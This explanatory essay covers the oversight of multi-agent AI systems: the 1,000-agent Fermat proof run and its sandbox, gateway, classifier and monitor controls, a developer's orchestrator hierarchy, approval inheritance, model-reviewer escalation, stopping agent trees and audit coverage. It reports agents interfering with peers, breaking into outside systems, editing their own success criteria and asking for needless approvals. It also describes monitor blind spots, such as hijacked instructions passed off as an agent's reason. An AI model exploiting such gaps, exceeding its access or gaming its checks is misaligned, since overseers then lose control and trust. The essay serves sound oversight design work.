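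Letting peers stop one another's jobs can help the group. Runs in which agents interfered usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, probably because some of the jobs they stopped were less important. But results also improved when only the lead could change jobs, which left the decision to an agent instructed to consider everyone's work.

A limit on host calls would not have prevented the fight over the Python program, because the agents had administrator rights on the shared machine and could kill processes from a shell. The operating system has to separate the agents as well, for example with accounts that can't control one another's processes. Even then, three agents with incompatible instructions could keep overwriting the same files until a parent agent or a person chose a version.

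These experiments don't measure whether a parent would stop its own child at the right moment. Agents may also fail to step in when they should. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that, in a real incident it examined, there is no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the group.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to a parent's task. An AI supervisor watches a worker agent and, before each action that can't be undone, decides whether to allow it or replace it with another. It can replace only one action per run. The test penalizes the supervisor both for letting a mistake through and for disrupting a worker that would have succeeded. The supervisor can't send the worker messages, so the test doesn't cover steering.

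## Reports from large runs, and what human overseers can see and stop

In November 2026, Anthropic reported that 1,000 agents had written a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just over a day. A month earlier, one developer's agents had made about 5,000 commits in two weeks. These cases show which decisions people keep for themselves when they have more agents than they can watch. Since each is a single case described by the people who ran it, they can't establish how such runs usually go.

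### A thousand agents and one theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. Formalizing the proof means writing it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline of the company's first successful formalization, which took about eleven days in August 2026. A researcher directed dozens of agents, which coordinated through Prove2Me, a platform that tracks how each statement splits into smaller ones. Earlier attempts without Prove2Me had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project.

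*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the second run, for which Anthropic removed both the platform and the researcher. People fixed the team's size and roles in advance, with one lead and 999 helpers. The agents received 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 smaller results that the August run had already proved. The prompt instructed the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers to expect work from the lead and ask if a task was unclear.

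Each agent had a shell, a file editor, Lean with its mathematics library, its own Git branch and access to a shared database. None of these is a host call for creating or stopping an agent. The lead could assign work, but it relied on the helpers to follow its instructions, as did the "CEO" in Anthropic's game-building experiment.

#### What the database did

The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. Anthropic chose SQL, the standard language for databases, partly because a SQL database can handle many agents writing at once. A helper could claim a task with a command like this:

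```
UPDATE tasks SET owner = 'helper-412'
WHERE id = 37 AND owner IS NULL;
```

If two helpers try to claim task 37 at the same moment, the database accepts one claim, and the other changes nothing because the task already has an owner. This prevents duplicate work only if the helpers check for a claim before they start.

Finished proofs went into a shared Git repository, where a grader checked each one.

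#### The safety controls

Anthropic combined several controls because it believes that no single layer can contain a team of agents:

- **Sandboxes.** Each agent worked on its own lightweight virtual machine, with no internet access.
- **A gateway.** The only way out of a sandbox was a connection to a gateway. The gateway called the Claude model on the agent's behalf and passed its requests to the shared repository and database.
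- **A check before each action.** A classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into categories, examined every shell command and file edit before it ran.
- **A review of the record.** An offline monitor, which works separately from the live run, reviewed every action.

The sandboxes and the gateway limit what an agent can reach, whatever its model does. The classifier can block only the harmful commands it detects, and an offline monitor can find them only after they have run. All 1,000 agents read from and wrote to the same database, so one agent's false note could mislead many others, although outsiders had few ways to plant one because the agents had no internet access.

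#### What went wrong, and what the run achieved

Anthropic first ran many agents on one machine, which reached its limits at about 100 agents. It had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Using separate machines solved that problem, but the agents then needed another way to share their work, so Anthropic added the database.

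During the run, the host sent the lead 19 automatic reminders that gave the time left and encouraged it to keep going. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* says this model sometimes ends a turn before a long task is finished, which may be why the lead needed them.

| | August run | November run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Direction | A researcher and Prove2Me | A lead agent |
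| Time | About 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Text the models produced | About 6 billion tokens | About 2 billion tokens |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |

The November run took about a ninth of the time and produced a much shorter proof. But it also used a newer model and 47 results from the August run, so the comparison doesn't show how much the larger team or the database contributed. Anthropic calls the run a toy experiment. The company also featured the result in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), its announcement of the model the agents used, so it had a commercial reason to present the run well.

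The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports the view of a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. He thinks the August proof adds nothing new about mathematics but is strong evidence of what formalization can now do.

Proofs suit a very large team because Lean rejects a faulty step whoever wrote it. A careless helper can waste tokens but can't get a false result into the finished proof. The billing repair has no equally reliable check, since all the tests can pass while some invoices are still wrong. Anthropic still needed the monitors for the proof work, because a valid proof is not evidence that the agents behaved well while writing it.

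### One developer and an orchestrator

Oskar Groth is the only person at Cindori, a company that makes Mac apps. Groth used to run several coding agents at once and was the only connection between them, copying bug reports between conversations and trying to remember which agent was changing which code. In summer 2026, OpenAI's Codex app gained host calls that let one thread (a conversation with an agent) start new threads and send messages to others. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (2026), Groth describes a way of working built on those calls.

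Each project had an orchestrator, an agent that wrote no code itself. It opened a visible thread for each piece of work, coordinated the threads and collected their questions so Groth could answer them in one place. Symbols in a thread's title showed what kind of work it was and whether it needed a decision. The orchestrator also kept a list of current priorities on GitHub, which hosts the code.

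After about a month, Groth thought this worked fairly well but still had to step into individual threads often. Groth then moved the same set-up to Claude Code with Opus 5.5, and found the new model much better at delegating, following up and raising only what needed a decision.

The system now has more levels. Each product or area, such as customer support, has an orchestrator with agents called "owners" under it. Each owner is responsible for one result and works in its own copy of the code. Another orchestrator above them all sends new work to the right area, follows up on stalled jobs and gives Groth one summary each morning.

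Backdrop, one of the apps, received 65 to 92 commits a week in the first three weeks with the Codex orchestrator. That was more than in most earlier weeks of the year, but fewer than the 144 in one week of March. In the week of 5 October, with Claude, it received 1,516. Commits are a poor measure of progress, and part of the increase may come from smaller commits, since Groth used to work for a day or more before making one.

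Sensei, another of the apps, merged 662 pull requests in five days, or about 132 a day. Someone who read every one in an eight-hour day would have less than four minutes for each. In Groth's system, a fresh agent reviews them, and Groth now describes their own attention as the bottleneck.

Zehentleitner (2026), in *Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window*, reports a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. Seven agents, one of them coordinating the rest, built a system in 78 hours. Zehentleitner spent 20 to 24 hours supervising, more than a quarter of the time the project ran, even with only one agent to talk to.

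### When one agent does better

Two weeks before it published the 1,000-agent run, Anthropic advised many of its business customers to use fewer child agents. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that in comparisons at several companies, a single agent often gave better answers than a parent with specialised children, and was often faster and cheaper. The single agent used "skills", packages of instructions that it loads only when a task needs them.

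One company had about a dozen specialist agents behind its customer service agent, which made it hard to keep a consistent tone and left customers waiting while work passed between them. Anthropic often sees designs in which one component classifies the request, another plans the steps, several more handle different kinds of customer, and an orchestrator coordinates them. Current models no longer need most of this structure. In many cases, a clear prompt, four or five simple data tools and firm checks on the output would handle most of the work. Anthropic suspects that some companies have so many agents because each department builds its own, so the design copies the organisation chart.

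Anthropic still recommends child agents in three situations: when a long context measurably harms the agent's work, when several tasks can run in parallel and nobody needs their contexts afterwards, and when one agent has trouble choosing among its tools or has conflicting instructions. The Fermat run and Groth's separate bug fixes fit the second situation well. A customer service conversation usually has little to run in parallel, because it has one thread of work and one person waiting for an answer.

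Anthropic also lists separate permissions as a use for child agents, and keeping permissions separate can matter more than a gain in speed. If the developer in the billing repair merged the child that reads strangers' bug reports into the parent, those reports would go straight into the context of an agent that can run commands. Merging a child into the parent is safer when the child has the same tools and reads nothing the parent doesn't.

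Models can also create too many child agents when no one designed them to. In its prompting guide, Anthropic lists this as a behaviour of Fable 5.2 and tells developers to set expectations about when the model should use child agents.

### How many agents a person can follow

Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that large swarms of agents should be illegal because people can't keep track of them. Davenport, who co-wrote a book on agents, puts the limit at perhaps fewer than ten agents and points to an OpenAI run with about 10,000. This is a rough judgment, but Groth quotes one developer who found it exhausting to switch between up to ten agents all day. If one person could follow ten agents, following the Fermat agents would have taken 100 people for the full 28.7 hours.

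Anthropic makes a related point in its research on groups of agents, which found the conflicts described earlier. Existing institutions assume that human-speed oversight is enough, which may stop being true as agents interact more with one another.

A ban on large groups makes sense if safety depends on a person following every agent. The Fermat run relied instead on sandboxes, automatic checks and a result that software could verify. That seems acceptable for a mathematical proof on isolated machines, but it would be much less so for 1,000 agents with access to customers' accounts, where a mistake could do harm before anyone found it and no program could confirm that the work was right.

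### Seeing the tree and who started each agent

A person overseeing a tree of agents needs to know which agents exist, who started each one, what it is supposed to do and whether it is still running. This information is most reliable when the host records it. Eisenach and colleagues store it in L3M's shared Git repository. A ledger lists every agent and its parent. Each agent's name also includes its parent's, so alice/main/worker is a child of alice/main. Each agent has a log that only the host can write, which starts with the agent's full system prompt and then records its messages, tool calls, results, and changes to its grant and budget. A parent can read the logs of all its descendants, and a person can inspect the ledger and logs with ordinary Git commands.

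In OpenAI's hosted mode, a developer can see that /root/reader exists but can't read its encrypted task.

Groth relied partly on what the agents wrote to monitor the tree. At first, symbols in the thread titles showed which threads were stuck or needed a decision. Groth dropped these because the Claude app already displays each thread's state. The app's display should also be more dependable, since a stuck agent may not update its own title. A model still writes the morning summary, so Groth could easily miss a problem that the orchestrator left out.

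A child that an agent launches from a shell may not appear in any of these views. L3M makes such a child less likely because its ordinary shell has no network access, so a second agent started there couldn't reach a model provider.

### What one approval covers

A developer who approves a parent agent is usually also approving children that don't exist yet. If the developer lets the root agent in L3M push code to branches under billing/, the root can pass that permission to a child, and the child can pass it to a helper, without anyone asking the developer again. So the developer should read the root's grant as a list of what any agent in the tree might do.

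Other systems differ in when, or whether, a person approves new agents. On x1agent, a person approves each pairing of parent and child agents. Anthropic's dynamic workflows can start many agents without an approval step. In the Fermat run, people set the number of agents and their tools before the start, so there were no requests for child agents to review during the run.

A person can also approve content instead of an agent. In L3M, an agent can edit a Makefile, a file of commands for building a program, but only a person can "bless" it. The host stores a hash of the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls. It runs the blessed Makefile only while all of these stay the same, so an edit by any agent cancels the blessing. The model can't add arguments. This works for a fixed set of commands that agents run often, but someone has to reread the file after every change.

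Liu writes that authority can grow across tools when agents delegate to child agents, and recommends giving agents only the permissions they need and requiring explicit approval for certain actions. These recommendations are Liu's own, not United Nations University policy, and they draw on a review of research, documentation and code rather than tests of the controls. To apply them to a tree of agents, an institution would also have to write down whether an approval passes from parent to child, because products differ widely on this.

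### Asking a person only when two models disagree

Asking a person about every risky command doesn't work for long, because people run out of attention. L3M therefore has a second model review each risky call first. By default, calls to "tame" tools skip this review, while shell commands always go through it.

The procedure has a fixed number of rounds:

1. A reviewer model receives the name of the tool, its arguments and the agent's reason for the call. It answers "safe" or "wild" and may suggest a safer way to do the same thing. The reviewer has no tools of its own.
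2. The verdict goes back to the agent, even if it is "safe". The agent can keep the call, switch to another method or withdraw it. If the agent keeps a call that the reviewer considers safe, the call runs.
3. If the agent keeps a call that the reviewer considers wild, it has to defend it, and the reviewer judges again. By default there is one such round.
4. If they still disagree, the host shows a person the call, the agent's reason and the reviewer's verdict, and the person decides.

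Suppose the tester in the billing repair wants to use a shell command to search the code for "discount". The reviewer might point it to the built-in search tool, which needs no review, so nobody has to be interrupted. If the tester wants to run a script that empties the test database, the reviewer might object, and the tester might reply that the database is only a copy. The developer would hear about it only if the reviewer still objected.

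The procedure fails safely. If the host can't reach the reviewer, or the reply contains no clear verdict, the call counts as wild. If nobody is present to settle a disagreement, the default answer is no. Eisenach and colleagues also proved that a reviewed call runs only if the agent kept a "safe" verdict or a person approved the call.

This saves a lot of human attention. In the benchmark described earlier, 2.4% of shell commands ended in a disagreement, so a person would have had to answer about 24 questions per 1,000 commands. Even that rate may be too high for a run as large as the Fermat run. If 1,000 agents each ran 100 shell commands and disagreements were equally common, someone would have to answer 2,400 questions.

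**A disagreement between models is an imperfect sign of danger.** If the reviewer wrongly accepts a harmful command, no person hears about it. The reviewer also depends on the agent's stated reason for the command. If a hijacked reader gets the parent to run a command, the parent may repeat the reader's claim as its reason, and the reviewer cannot detect that the command came from a stranger's bug report. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that a reason can omit where a value came from or what private data a request carries. They treat review as an extra layer and the tokens as the real boundary.

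The reviewer is also usually a smaller model than the agent, or the same model if nobody has configured a smaller one. A smaller model may miss what a stronger one hides in a long command, and the same model may repeat the agent's mistake.

Evidence from another reviewer supports this caution. Olickel (2026), in *Models watching models*, used a fast classifier called Jev to score 220,297 real tool calls. Jev flagged 3,814 of them (1.73%) as dangerous, including edits in which agents had changed their own plans or criteria for success. Olickel found Jev useful but wouldn't trust it to secure agents. Jev flagged calls that scored 0.5 or more. Another 3,014 scored between 0.45 and 0.5, so lowering the threshold to 0.45 would have flagged nearly 80% more calls.

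Review by a second model works well for sorting routine commands, but it is a poor substitute for a person when a single mistake would be serious, such as sending refunds to a thousand customers. L3M has a stricter setting that reviews every call, but it still alerts a person only when the two models disagree. For actions like the refunds, the host should ask a person even if both models agree.

Asking for approval too often can also cause problems. Anthropic's prompting guide warns that agents running on Fable 5.2 may ask for approvals they don't need or hold back routine work. If most requests are unnecessary, people may start approving them without reading them.

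### Stopping the tree and pausing new children

Stopping a parent agent can leave its children running, as happens with some of OpenClaw's stop commands. L3M's "retire" command applies to an agent and all its descendants, including any that are asleep, which could otherwise wake later when mail arrives or some condition becomes true. A background program called the daemon wakes these agents. Killing only the daemon would leave the sleeping agents asleep, but the running ones would continue because each calls the model itself.

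In the Fermat run, every call to the model went through the gateway. Closing the gateway would stop all 1,000 agents from choosing another action, although a command already running in a sandbox could continue until someone shut down the sandbox. This makes the gateway an effective way to stop the agents, provided they have no other route to the model.

Groth's orchestrators and owners are separate sessions, and some other work runs on a schedule. To stop everything, a person would have to check the orchestrator, the owners and the scheduled tasks.

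A person may also need to prevent new children before stopping the existing ones. Otherwise, a parent whose tester has stopped may start another. In L3M, a person can set the entry for creating children to "off" in an agent's grant. The host looks up that grant at each request, so it should refuse the next child. But every agent has its own grant, so the person would have to change it for each agent that can create children. Revoking a spawn grant on x1agent or lowering OpenClaw's depth limit has a similar effect. OpenAI's cap on how many children work at once doesn't prevent replacements.

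Liu recommends that institutions make it possible to interrupt, resume and reverse any action that changes something. One reason is that an agent may keep working after the person in charge has changed their mind, or past the point where it should have asked for approval. L3M meets part of this recommendation, since it can rewind an agent to an earlier turn and restore files the agent changed through reversible actions. It can't reverse a push or a web request, so interrupting those is only useful before they happen.

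### Whether monitors and records cover every child

Overseers can have transcripts of a run and still miss the ones that matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first used an agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across that set in August, while preparing records for an outside evaluator, and found the fourth case, which had happened in January.

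Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including the logs of child agents. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious. Nothing in the account suggests that the missed case involved a child agent. But whoever searches the records has to decide which logs to include, and a search of only the parents' transcripts would miss what a child did on its own.

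Coverage is easier to guarantee when the host sits between the agent and everything else. The Fermat monitors could cover all the agents because every agent had the same kind of sandbox and the same single connection. In L3M, the host writes to the log before it lets an action start, so an agent can't act without leaving a record. A crash can still leave a gap, because carrying out an action and recording its result are separate steps. For example, the log might show that an agent tried to push code but not whether the push succeeded.

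When a conversation in a long run becomes too long for the model, many hosts replace the older part with a summary, a process engineers call compaction. Liu warns that this can make an agent's history hard to audit if the vendor doesn't reveal how it produces the summary. L3M gives the model the summary but keeps the original records in the log. An institution choosing a host should ask for the original records to be kept, and should ask whether this applies to child agents too.

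### Who answers for a child's act

A child agent can't take responsibility for anything, so someone has to be able to trace its actions to a person. Good records make this much easier. L3M's host writes the sender and time on every message between agents, which prevents a child from posing as its parent. The ledger records the grants that agents and people have issued. In Groth's system, each owner has its own branch and a GitHub issue that describes its goal.

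Suppose the reader in the billing repair sends a customer's details to a website. If the developer's grant combined the invoices with access to that website, the leak resulted from that choice. If the website wasn't in the reader's grant, the host's check failed, and the people who built or configured the host have to explain why.

Liu treats settings such as permissions, approval rules and interruption handling as governance decisions, and wants institutions to document them. Liu also recommends that regulators require evidence about the host when public bodies buy agent systems, with stricter requirements for riskier uses. This would at least establish, before anything goes wrong, who chose the settings. It wouldn't settle legal liability, which can also depend on contracts and what each person could have foreseen.

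Responsibility is hardest to determine when a person formally accepts work without having time to examine it. If agents merge 132 changes a day and one change corrupts customers' files, the records can be used to identify which agents wrote and reviewed it and which orchestrator assigned it. The only person involved set up the system and may never have seen the change.
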